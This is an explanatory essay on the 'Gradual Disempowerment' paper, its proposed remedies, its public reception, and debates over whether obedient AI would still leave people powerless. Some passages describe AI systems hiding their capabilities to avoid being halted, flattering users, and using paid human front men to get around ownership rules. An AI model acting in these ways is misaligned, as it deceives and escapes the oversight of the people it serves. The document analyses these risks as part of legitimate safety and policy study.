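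The third reason is that every system has the same incentive to replace people. A regulator that supervises firms whose software makes thousands of decisions an hour will want software of its own. A newspaper that might expose those firms has to compete for readers with machine-written news that costs almost nothing to produce. Checks work best when institutions fail for different reasons and at different times, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these institutions to fail together.

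Later writers have built on this part of the argument, though with more confidence than the evidence allows. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values by which they govern everything else. On its account, a damaged culture produces bad politics, which produces weak regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and damages culture further. It supports this by claiming that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how large those effects are, and the source cited for the claim dates from 2014, before most of the research was done.

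*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines the world around 2049, adds that governments rush to help visibly collapsing industries and neglect the slow decline in people's economic role. Any institution that tries to correct another is short-sighted in the same way, so the corrections fail. This is plausible, but governments sometimes act on slow problems. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer before most people had noticed any harm.

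### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe strengthens the danger. He thinks the argument leaves out loops that would weaken it, since people who lose from a new technology tend to organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. European labour protections might absorb much of the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could slow deployment by order.

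The omission is real, but his examples give limited comfort. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear. Differences between countries are a stronger point. A cautious country might fall behind its rivals in wealth and arms, as the paper predicts, but it could stay rich enough to carry on. The paper does not work out how far behind it would fall.

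A reader on LessWrong had a similar complaint soon after Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper there. The reader found it much easier to believe that a small group would use AI to gain most power than that everybody would lose, and asked what would stop a politician from winning office by promising to feed people instead of building "gold statues in favor of AI gods". A co-author replied that they could picture serious disempowerment even if the safeguards the reader relied on partly held, and that they expected the limits on legal rights for AI systems to fail first. The reader still wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step was believable and the end was AI in control and people starving. That seems a fair request, because the paper describes many pressures but does not follow one country through them year by year, which makes it hard to see where an election or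 a revolt would have changed the outcome.

### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers start by measuring disempowerment. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, researchers could estimate how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For the state, they could track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

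These figures would be useful but hard to interpret, because an alarming number, like the fall in labour's share, may have an ordinary cause. Mowshowitz, who went through the remedies one at a time, asked more bluntly what anybody would do after finding a problem.

A second group of remedies would limit AI's influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue, with the proceeds going to people. They propose rules that require human oversight of key decisions, restrict how independently AI can act in important areas, and limit its ability to own assets or trade in markets. They also want cultural norms in favour of human control and against AI that nobody can hold to account.

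Mowshowitz supports the tax in principle, but he expects people to disguise AI income as their own. If a translator runs every document through an AI system and corrects a few words, it is hard to say how much of the income came from the AI. If most people worked under AI direction, nearly all income would be AI income in some sense. This objection applies most strongly to a tax that singles out AI. A government could tax profits or spending in general without working out who did the work, but it would still need enough political support to keep the tax.

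He objects that an AI system could get around the ownership rules by paying a person to act as its "sock puppet", holding the bank account and signing whatever the system puts forward. Many people would take the money. Banks and tax authorities already catch some criminals who hide behind shell companies with hired directors, but they are looking for a human owner who ends up with the money, and in this case there might not be one.

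Human oversight could also become a formality because an overseer who doesn't understand a decision, and knows that arguing with the system slows everything down, is likely to approve it or be replaced by someone who will. Any country that insisted on real oversight would lose business to countries that didn't, and Mowshowitz asks whether supporters of such rules intend to force every nation to adopt them. He thinks restraining the use of AI everywhere would be much harder than pausing its development, which governments have not managed either. Cultural norms bind only people, and only when others can see and punish a breach.

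Kulveit and colleagues disagree with him less than this might suggest. They describe limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, since firms and governments would still gain by evading or dropping them.

The third group of remedies would strengthen people's influence instead of restricting AI. The suggestions include:

- faster and more representative democratic procedures;
- a requirement that AI systems, or what they produce, be understandable enough for people to find their own way through law, science and government;
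- AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with the speed of other AI systems;
- institutions that would still serve people who no longer had an economic role;
- better forecasting, for instance with markets that estimate what would happen if a government adopted a policy, and tools that help large groups to bargain together.

Mowshowitz calls many of these proposals vague. He expects people to try versions of all of them, and thinks they would make the situation less hopeless without solving the main problem. He also expects the requirement for understandable AI to become more burdensome as the systems improve, and expects the systems to find ways around it.

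In the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors expressed doubts about the delegates. Even if everybody had a perfectly loyal AI delegate, the delegates might fail to solve problems that require large groups to cooperate. The author was unsure about this, and said it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone involved gets smarter. None of the paper's authors responded there to Mowshowitz's points about disguised income, human front men or borders.

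The fourth group is a research programme that Kulveit and colleagues call ecosystem alignment. Its aim is to learn how to preserve human values and influence in a whole society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. They think it might draw on ecology, complexity science and institutional economics, which studies how rules and organisations shape economic behaviour. They see a need for this research because nobody has a convincing picture of a society that uses very capable AI throughout and still leaves people in charge, so it is unclear what the other remedies should aim for. In the abstract, they go further and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

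Mowshowitz's fallback is to solve alignment and then ask an aligned AI that is smarter than people what to do. He would not want to rely on this plan, because by the time such a system existed, developers might have taken irreversible steps, such as releasing very capable models to everyone.

Another reader of his post wondered whether early work could help. The reader argued that if millions of people will one day see the problem and still fail to act, a tiny field with little money and few allies seems even less likely to succeed today. They compared the field to a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020, and asked what chance that group would have had of preventing them. The argument, which the reader called tentative, is stronger against political campaigns than against research, since a later government could adopt a well-tested remedy.

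### No probability, date or threshold

Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely gradual disempowerment is or when it might happen. The only probability and dates in the paper come from a quoted 2024 passage by Andrew Critch. One commenter on LessWrong put the chance at about 40%, against roughly 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI, but that 40% also covered extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, so it is not an estimate of the paper's scenario alone.

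The paper also leaves open how much influence people could lose before the loss became permanent, and lists such thresholds among the questions for future research. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* calls this point the "reversibility threshold" but doesn't give it a value either. This especially weakens the case for measurement, because a government could learn that AI made 30% of major corporate decisions and still not know whether it had decades to respond or was already too late.

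The timing is just as uncertain, and the word "gradual" may mislead people about it. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who summarised the paper and thought the process could take five to ten years. Mowshowitz also distinguishes extinction from the earlier point when people no longer have any realistic way to recover. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, had put extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. Mowshowitz found this plausible. He thought humanity might already have passed the point of no return, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model for anyone to download, and people might not be willing to take the remaining ways out.

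## How was the paper launched, and how did it reach its readers?

Kulveit and colleagues submitted "Gradual Disempowerment", a 19-page paper, to arXiv on 28 January 2025. Eight days earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made Mowshowitz wonder whether humanity still had a way out. They uploaded a revised version of the paper the next day and announced it on 30 January. Some of the people who argued about it in the following days had read little more than the announcement.

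### The announcement

The authors announced the paper on LessWrong and the EA Forum on the same day, set up a website for it and started a thread on X. Both forum posts consisted of a few links and an executive summary of about 460 words.

They begin the summary by contrasting their scenario with the sudden loss of control that most readers of these forums already knew about. Then they take a few sentences to answer two likely objections from sceptics, that new technology has usually left people better off and that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Their answers use the arguments about dependence on people and mutual reinforcement. They end by admitting that nobody has a concrete plan and warning that the process could lead to extinction.

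The text was too short to cover everything. It leaves out the term "implicit alignment", though it includes the idea, and gives culture only a few phrases. It also leaves out relative disempowerment, the comfortable middle case. That case is easier to believe than extinction, so omitting it probably made the argument look more extreme than it is.

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

The LessWrong post drew much more discussion, with 52 comments in an early copy of the page. On 4 February, the audio feed LessWrong (Curated & Popular) carried a reading of it. The feed takes every post that the site's moderators feature and every post with at least 125 karma, a score based on users' votes. If it followed the same rule then as it did in January 2026, the post was featured or reached 125 karma within five days. LessWrong users also vote on older posts in an annual review, but posts from 2025 do not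 come up until the end of 2026.

Several commenters on Kulveit and colleagues' post said they did not know the paper well. One doubted that the scenario could happen if every AI system reliably did what its designers intended, but added that they might be misunderstanding something because they hadn't read the paper in detail. That comment drew some of the longest replies in the discussion. Another commenter complained that the authors had ignored how bureaucracies and corporations were taking influence from people long before AI. One of the authors answered, with some exasperation, that they had spent hours on this point while writing the paper. The commenter, who had only skimmed it, agreed that the full version covered the subject more fully but did not withdraw the complaint.

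Other commenters checked details. One questioned the claim that a falling labour share would reduce what households can spend, since this follows only if the share falls faster than total purchasing power grows. Another noted that the paper cites a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as an argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although one of the essay's scenarios is sudden. The comments therefore served partly as peer review, though the total of 52 is better evidence of interest in the question than of careful reading.

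One author also acknowledged there, in a point missing from the announcement, that the paper does not spell out how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. They said much of their own interest in the subject came from thinking that it makes a takeover more likely, but warned that their co-authors might not endorse everything they wrote. The abstract and the summary instead start by contrasting gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover, which made the paper easy to describe.

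The post by Kulveit and colleagues drew little response on the EA Forum. On 7 February, eight days after it went up, it had 36 karma and four comments, all from an exchange between two people. Matthew Barnett commented first, within five hours, asking whether a peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. Ian Turner challenged him, Barnett answered, and Turner replied on 5 February. Many effective altruists also read LessWrong, where the same text drew a livelier argument, so the low figures may not mean they were uninterested.

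### Todd, Cowen and Mowshowitz

Three well-known writers wrote about the paper for their own audiences in the first weeks after its release. Benjamin Todd summarised it in a thread. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, called it "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but said he was very far from convinced. Mowshowitz then replied to Cowen at length in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

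Mowshowitz's article probably did the most to spread the argument in detail. He had been trying to make a similar case, "with little success", and hoped that a formal paper would be more credible. He reproduced nearly the whole executive summary, then all six core claims with comments on each, so his subscribers got the structure of the argument, which people who read only the forum posts did not.

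Mowshowitz spent much of the article on Cowen, who he thought had answered an argument that nobody was making. Cowen had looked for a reason to expect AI systems to collude against people and found none. But the paper does not depend on collusion, and a reader of the newsletter pointed out that the word never appears in it. Mowshowitz took Cowen's misreading as a sign that communication had failed again. Cowen was a sympathetic and clever reader, so his mistake suggests that people used to takeover stories will look for a conspiracy in this argument too.

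Two comments under the newsletter show that the paper had reached readers outside research. One subscriber questioned whether Cowen was worth so much effort and would rather have seen Mowshowitz pitch the argument to Elon Musk, who then had considerable influence in Washington. Another, who said they were young, found the conclusion unavoidable and asked what a regular person should do about it. The paper offers little guidance on that question, since nearly all its proposals are for governments, companies or research groups to carry out.

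The Decoder, an online news outlet that covers AI, also reported on the paper in an undated article, *Study warns*. It explained relative and absolute disempowerment for each of the economy, culture and the state, in more detail than the authors' own summary. The article quoted nobody outside the team, so it spread the paper's claims without testing them.

### The conference version

In July 2025 the authors published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major conference. Titles in ICML's position paper track, where researchers argue for a view instead of reporting new results, begin with "Position". The new title states that humanity faces an existential risk, without estimating how large it is, whereas the original only named a subject.

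The conference version is 11 pages long and the manuscript 19, but ICML prints in two dense columns, so the cut is smaller than the page counts suggest. The abstract hardly changed. In January the authors wrote that AI might pursue bad incentives more aggressively than people do, and by July they had changed this to say that AI may amplify existing misalignments. The new wording puts slightly more weight on the faults of present institutions. For the plain-language summary on ICML's website, the authors reused the five-paragraph executive summary that forum readers had seen in January.

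ICML asks reviewers of position papers to judge whether a view deserves discussion, so acceptance did not mean that the reviewers agreed with the paper. As machine learning researchers, they were also not the obvious people to check its claims about wages, taxation or the history of democracy. Acceptance mainly widened the paper's audience, since researchers who never open LessWrong could now find the argument in the proceedings of their own conference and cite it as a published paper.

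### The Guardian, podcasts and courses

Duvenaud did much of the publicity that followed. In spring 2025 he wrote an article for the *Guardian* under the headline "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". According to *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he used examples from everyday working life. Friends lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones. Companies freeze hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. People who keep their jobs spend more and more of the day accepting suggestions from a charming assistant. The institute studies technology and society at the University of Toronto, and Duvenaud holds a chair there.

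He also proposed four steps, which follow the paper's four groups of remedies in order. But the tone seems to have been different. In January the authors had stressed that nobody had a plausible plan, whereas the institute presents the article as a call to act on an outcome that isn't inevitable. The two positions are compatible, but newspaper readers probably came away with more hope than forum readers did.

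By the summer the paper had begun to attract students. On 30 July a participant in MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, posted *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) on LessWrong under the name GideonF. GideonF described the literature on gradual disempowerment as "small but growing". Four of the six *Gradual Disempowerment* authors had mentored the project, so some of that growth came from them.

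The rest of the publicity was mostly spoken. In September Krueger went on Wright's Nonzero podcast. On 23 December the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, released *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025) on its own podcast. The episode runs for more than an hour and covers property rights, states that no longer need their people, and how researchers might study life after AGI. Wiblin interviewed Duvenaud on 21 August 2025, but 80,000 Hours did not release the recording until January 2026, a year after the paper came out.

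In the interview, Duvenaud adapted the argument for a general audience. The paper explains cost advantages and gaps in governance, while Duvenaud told Wiblin that letting a human surgeon operate would one day look like bringing a child to work and handing them the scalpel. To illustrate the paper's view that culture evolves, he used the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said rejected both violence and sex and no longer exists. He also pictured unemployed citizens becoming full-time activists, because the only way left to get richer would be to persuade the government to raise their group's basic income.

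These examples are vivid and make the mechanisms easier to remember than the paper does, but they are weaker as evidence. The Cathars disappeared largely because the Catholic Church and the French crown crushed them, which better illustrates a culture losing to a stronger one than a culture failing its own members.

Duvenaud also told Wiblin that he thought the most likely course was gradual disempowerment for a while, until machines did much of the military's work and people had lost touch with the state, and then something faster, such as a coup. He said the paper's point was narrower, that people could end up just as powerless even if the fast part never came. This fits what his co-author had written on LessWrong a year earlier. Podcast listeners heard about the connection between slow and sudden loss, which readers of the January summary would have had to work out for themselves.

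On 17 October 2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, published a guide to the paper for newcomers, Chakravorty and Erwan's *Gradual disempowerment summary* (2025). The guide opens in an imagined 2040 in which money is abundant, AI companions are the best conversationalists anyone has met, and nobody has a job or any power to change things. This is the comfortable middle case that the authors had left out of their announcement, and it is closer to the simple story that the LessWrong reader had asked for, although it begins with the outcome.

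### Which audiences it reached

Most of these outlets (LessWrong, the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and BlueDot Impact) already had an audience that worried about AI. The exceptions are the *Guardian* article, Wright's podcast and the ICML paper, where one or more of the authors made the case themselves. None of the outlets published figures showing how many different people they reached. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, says it has more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers, but that doesn't show how many people listened to Duvenaud.

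In a copy from 5 April 2026, a little over 14 months after the paper appeared, the reference site Longterm Wiki listed 49 citations and classed two of them as influential. It does not name its source, but the count probably comes from the search engine Semantic Scholar, which labels a citation "influential" when the later paper appears to build on the earlier one. If so, most of the 49 papers may mention gradual disempowerment only in passing, though software that judges this from the text can easily miss a paper's influence. Some readers were outside computer science, including Jedlička, who is at an institute of philosophy and whose critique appeared in 2026.

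The absence of economists matters most, because the paper relies on their models and makes claims about wages and consumption. Cowen, the only economist whose response featured prominently in the early discussion, was unpersuaded. Duvenaud told Wiblin that many people "get off the bus" at the first step because they think the authors have fallen for the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He granted that people could in principle always do something useful, but said that employing them might not be worth the trouble, just as firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Wiblin thought economists had good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take a long time, but that these reasons would only delay it. An economist could accept all of this and still ask how much trouble employing people would have to be, which neither man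 estimated.

The general press seems to have treated the paper as opinion. The *Guardian* ran an article by Duvenaud, one of the authors, rather than sending a reporter to find out whether other experts believed him. The Decoder reported on the paper, but its readers already follow AI news. Some legislators may well have seen the *Guardian* article, in which Duvenaud asked for oversight and regulation, but none of the replies in these forums, newsletters and interviews is known to have come from a legislator.

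## If every AI obeyed its owner, could people still lose control?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, wrote the LessWrong comment that drew some of the longest replies. He doubted that people could lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe if researchers solved single-single alignment, which means that one AI system reliably does what one person or organisation intends. He added the condition that the alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of making an AI system aligned, must be small, so that nobody loses much by choosing an AI that serves them.

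Greenblatt argues that everyone could then have a capable AI representative. A pensioner can't invest as well as a bank's software, but her own software could, so her savings would grow about as fast as the bank's. People would also ask AI for advice before surrendering power. If a new law would leave them helpless in ten years, an honest adviser would tell them so, and they would oppose it.

If he is right, the paper adds little to what the field already feared. Either AI systems disobey, which is ordinary misalignment, or some people use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. "Gradual Disempowerment" claims more than that. As Wiblin summarised Duvenaud's view, people could lose control over the future even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals.

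### Copying the best strategy

The claim that people would keep their share depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is named after an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one.

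In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and AI. He started from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that people in that position should expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the future. If they are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 equal players, and by symmetry each can expect a hundredth of the influence.

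Under the assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures about as much influence. That influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can use it for whatever they later decide they want. People rely on their own AI to work out the strategy, so the argument requires that AI to be aligned with them.

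Strategy-stealing preserves the share of influence that somebody starts with, which may be very small. A worker with no savings has influence mainly because employers need her, and she loses that influence if AI takes over her job. Even the best investment software is little use to her if she has nothing to invest. Humanity could therefore keep 99% of its influence while most individuals lost nearly all of theirs. Greenblatt's argument is about humanity's total influence, and it is much weaker when applied to any particular person.

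Wei Dai saw another gap in Christiano's argument. Keeping influence is only useful if people can turn it into what they want, and some opportunities to do so may be temporary. The argument also works best for people who care about the distant future, since those who care less will spend their resources sooner. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition worked. Dai replied that even one such loss could deprive people of much of what the future might have offered. Christiano shared part of the worry. He could imagine people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thought this failure probably belonged in his post.

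### Whom the AI would serve

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that AI would mostly be aligned to institutions, and that institutions serve people less than they appear to. An insurance company's AI might do exactly what the company wants and pay fewer claims. The company needs people who will work for it and customers who can afford its policies, which limits how badly it can treat people. That need could shrink even if the AI obeyed the company perfectly.

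Kulveit developed the point in an essay about his conversations on gradual disempowerment. He thought Greenblatt's picture assumes that the principal (whoever the AI takes its instructions from) is a private individual with a faithful assistant running in the garage. On the current path, the more capable a system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government created it. For every person to have an equally good representative, individuals would have to gain a great deal of power from companies, states and bureaucracies. Kulveit considers that a radical restructuring of society, and he thinks the objection takes it for granted.

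This is a strong reply to the idea that obedience alone would protect people, but it is weaker against the whole objection. Companies already sell much the same AI to millions of customers, so a pensioner could have a good AI representative without owning the company that made it. She would still depend on that company being willing to sell her one that took her side, even against the company itself.

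### The price of an agreement

Duvenaud answered that a great deal depends on how hard it is to coordinate. He worried about a race to the bottom, in which competitors each give up something they all value because whoever keeps it loses. An aligned AI could see such a race coming and still be unable to get its owner out of it.

An example with invented payoffs shows why. Two firms can each keep people in charge of important decisions or hand those decisions to AI. If both keep people in charge, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. If both hand the decisions over, each gets 1. An honest adviser will tell either firm to hand them over, because 4 is better than 3 if the rival keeps people in charge, and 1 is better than 0 if it doesn't. Both firms follow good advice and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3.

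An agreement to keep people in charge is worth 2 to each firm, so the firms will make one if negotiating and enforcing it costs each of them less than that. If it costs more, they will give up control knowing exactly what they are losing. Greenblatt's adviser gives people foresight, which they already have in this case.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who has studied how small groups might use AI to seize power, thinks AI would probably make agreements easier to reach. In rough notes published after a couple of days with the paper, he pointed out that governments can regulate companies, that there are few leading AI companies and few leading states, and that they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Truthful AI could also help each side predict what the other would do.

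Davidson then gave a reason to doubt his own argument. Before one country's AI could trust a promise by another's, it might have to inspect the other system's training data and code for anything hidden. Each country would refuse to allow this, because the other's AI, which it couldn't verify, might pass secrets home. Countries have solved versions of this problem for nuclear weapons by agreeing to inspections of sites and missiles, but those inspectors can count missiles without reading the plans for building them.

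### Two teams in a race

Krueger explained the argument about competition with a model of two teams, only one of which insists on keeping humans in charge. The other team is faster because it never has to wait for a person to understand and approve a decision. If the faster team wins, its approach spreads, regardless of what most people would have preferred.

Greenblatt revised the model. He thought the careful team could delay for a while at the start to make its AI trustworthy, then let it work as fast as the rival's, without a person involved in every decision.

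Suppose the careful team is equally likely to start anywhere from 3 months behind to 3 months ahead, and is then delayed by one month. It stays ahead only if it was leading by more than a month, which is a 1 in 3 chance. If it then has a 1 in 2 chance of solving alignment, its chance of winning with its AI under control is 1 in 6. With no delay and no doubt about alignment, that chance would be 1 in 2.

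Of the other five cases in six, the careless team wins four. In the fifth, the careful team comes first but its AI is misaligned. Waiting longer doesn't obviously help, because a two-month delay leaves the careful team ahead in only 1 case in 6. The second month would have to raise that team's chance of solving alignment from one half to certainty just to keep the overall odds the same.

These odds are poor, but the careful team faces the delay only once. If it still leads afterward, nothing further slows it down. In Krueger's version, keeping humans in charge slows the team down for as long as they stay in charge. A team that works 10% more slowly than its rival loses a three-month lead in 30 months, and a larger lead only takes longer to lose.

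The same difference appears if the teams divide the world between them instead of racing to a finish. Imagine two blocs with half of the world's resources each. The careful bloc stops growing for a year while the other grows by 10%, and then both grow at the same rate. The careful bloc's share falls to about 48% and stays there. If it instead grows at 8% a year against its rival's 10%, its share falls to less than 29% after 50 years and about 14% after a century. The outcome therefore depends on whether the alignment tax is a one-time delay or permanently slower growth.

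Alignment may add only a one-time cost, because it is partly a matter of knowledge. Once somebody knows how to build a trustworthy system, the next one needn't cost much more than an untrustworthy one, and trustworthy systems can help design their successors. Davidson allows that the extra cost may instead continue because it gets harder to know what a person would want on reflection as AI systems become more capable and the activities they manage more complicated.

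#### What counts as being in charge

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz adds an assumption he thinks Kulveit and colleagues left out. He assumes that owners who let their AI systems act alone will beat owners who don't, at every level from individuals to governments. He imagines a world in which everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user. Users will get the best results by giving the AI a goal and letting it gather resources freely, and anyone who keeps interfering will lose to those who don't. People could lose control this way without any AI disobeying or misunderstanding an instruction.

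Greenblatt's careful team does something close to this once its delay is over. Whether it has kept control depends on what control means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently damage civilisation, notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, rules and authority involved. Permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, an owner who hasn't made a decision in years is still in control if her AI would obey when she recalled it.

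Competition clearly pushes owners to stop supervising their AI systems, but it is less clear that it pushes them to give up ownership. Davidson made this point against the paper's account of the economy, arguing that he could compete perfectly well by letting his AI systems earn as much as possible for him without oversight, and still own the proceeds. Something other than competition would have to weaken owners' power to recall their AI systems. For instance, some owners might give up that power to make a threat or promise believable, and others might no longer understand their affairs well enough to know when to use it.

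*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what could happen if ownership did pass to machines. Several AI systems hold resources, and each decides how much of its output to give to people and how much to add to its own resources. Each cares about people to some degree, and people gain less from each additional gift. If the systems differ in how much they care, the one that cares most does all the giving, because it already gives more than the others would think worthwhile. It therefore grows more slowly than they do. Its share of output shrinks until it can no longer give as much, and people receive less.

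Duvenaud makes the same prediction with his comparison to activists who protect monkeys: a protector that spends its resources on others falls behind those that don't. In the model, the generous system can still keep pace if a misaligned system that gives people nothing faces an expected penalty at least as large as the generous system's gift. If the generous system gives away 10% of its resources and the misaligned one has a 1 in 5 chance of a penalty, the penalty must take at least half of what the misaligned one has. Somebody has to impose that penalty. The model doesn't refute Greenblatt, because it starts with AI systems holding the resources that he expects people to keep.

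### Taking the advice

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disagreed that people would ask AI before making a serious mistake. He thought people who lack wisdom will not use AI that supplies it. To seek a second opinion, people have to suspect they are wrong and prefer an unwelcome answer to a flattering one. Many people already ignore the good doctors and financial advisers they have access to.

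Dai had found a similar problem in Christiano's proposal six years earlier. Christiano wanted AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it helps people stay informed and in control and lets them correct it. Dai argued that users make many mistakes, and that an AI which respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that pursues the user's real interests with all its ability. Unaligned systems could exploit the mistakes. Some good strategies might also be too subtle for the user to understand, so a system that waited for the user to understand them could never adopt them.

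Christiano answered that he had in mind what people would want on reflection. This was closer to making money for the user and keeping the user in control of the company and its profits than to an instruction such as starting a car company because cars are profitable. Another commenter listed six senses in which a preference could be "short-term" or "long-term" in this discussion, and was still confused. The commenter's main worry was that people often disagree with what they would think after long reflection, since the purpose of reflecting is to change one's mind. An AI that acted on what a user would want after reflection would therefore regularly upset that user.

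An obedient AI could therefore follow either people's current wishes or the wishes they would have after reflection. If it follows their current wishes, Byrnes's objection applies, and it will efficiently help them make mistakes. If it follows the wishes they would have after reflection, they may get better results, but they are no longer in charge in the ordinary sense. Christiano thought that a well-calibrated AI that understood people would be right on average when it overruled them. He may be correct, but those people would have to take that on trust.

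An adviser can also gain influence by being consulted. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only talk, and concludes that it becomes an actor at the rate its user stops second-guessing it, which its own answers drive. The user can give up control this way without ever agreeing to. A developer may check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but that will change as the conversations continue. Good advice probably earns trust faster than bad advice, so even an honest adviser would gain this influence. The harm depends on what happens if the adviser later changes or somebody else gains control of it.

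### Roger's three conditions

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, found the scenario hard to believe if AI was honest enough, AI systems didn't receive strong rights, and there was no global war. Under those conditions, he thought, people would understand what was happening, still own nearly everything, and have time to respond. Douglas replied that the limit on AI rights would probably fail first.

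Honesty is harder to secure than it sounds, because an AI can care about people and still have a reason to deceive them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a game in which people decide whether to halt an AI without knowing whether it is aligned. Let π be the chance that a highly capable AI is misaligned, A the benefit to people of continuing with an aligned one, and B, which is negative, the result of continuing with a misaligned one. People halt any AI they know to be highly capable if

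(1 − π)A + πB < 0.

With a 30% chance of misalignment, a benefit of 10 and a loss of 50, the expected value of letting the AI continue is 7 minus 15, or −8, so people halt it. A capable AI that shows its ability honestly therefore gets nothing, while one that hides its ability can expect to gain if it is likely enough to get away with it. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide as a misaligned one, because it also values the benefit of 10 that people would receive if they let it continue.

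Greenblatt could fairly reply that single-single alignment already excludes this case, because an AI that deceives its owner isn't doing what the owner intends. But many people would call an AI aligned if it cared about human welfare, as this one does. Roger's condition requires alignment in the stricter sense of doing what the owner intends.

Companies might also choose not to sell honest AI. This possibility was central to the strongest case Davidson could build for gradual disempowerment in a world where researchers had solved alignment. Customers like AI that flatters them, and governments like AI that approves of their plans. Developers have little reason to offer a system that talks frankly about the harm their products may do, and some may persuade themselves that their flattering system is truthful. A few careful people could still get honest AI and keep their share of wealth by copying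 the best strategies. But if that share were less than 1% of the world's wealth, it might not be enough to secure most of what the future could offer. Copying strategies also wouldn't help them in a vote, where the majority would outnumber them.

Davidson didn't find this very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thought this truthfulness might well carry over to questions that nobody can check. The developers' employees would also want accurate answers. Researchers could test how far truthfulness carries over by asking today's models questions whose answers the testers know but the models have no reason to think anyone knows.

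The condition on rights matters because an AI that can own property and keep its earnings competes with people on its own account. Davidson didn't think competition would push directly towards such rights, since an AI can make money for an owner just as well, but he could imagine people granting them out of sympathy for the AI systems they used. Some people already describe a chatbot as a close friend or partner, so Douglas's expectation that this limit would fail first isn't far-fetched. But a legislature would have to pass a law granting these rights in public, which gives opponents a clearer target than most of the changes in the paper do.

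A country that might accept a month's delay as a precaution in peacetime would be much less likely to do so in a global war, while its enemies were using AI in battle. War also justifies spending on things that consumers don't want, as it did in the United States in 1944. In the next war, the government might not need people to fight or to work in the factories.

### Everybody, or nearly everybody

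Davidson's main criticism is that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, in which a small group of people gains most of the power. He accepts that wages could disappear, that states could lose their reasons to look after citizens and that the owners of capital would become very powerful, but he doesn't see what would disempower those owners.

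In Davidson's account, a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether the present course will leave them powerless. Davidson asked why they would still compete so fiercely, or drift so far in their beliefs, that they all lost control. He couldn't think of a concrete trade-off that would force the American president, the Chinese leader and the heads of the AI companies to give it up. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

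That figure is an intuition, and he presented his notes as very rough. The argument behind it is harder to dismiss, and "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't answer it, because the paper describes pressures on institutions in general and says little about the people at the top. Still, an ordinary citizen whose work, taxes and vote no longer matter to anyone is in much the same position whether or not a few dozen people remain in charge.

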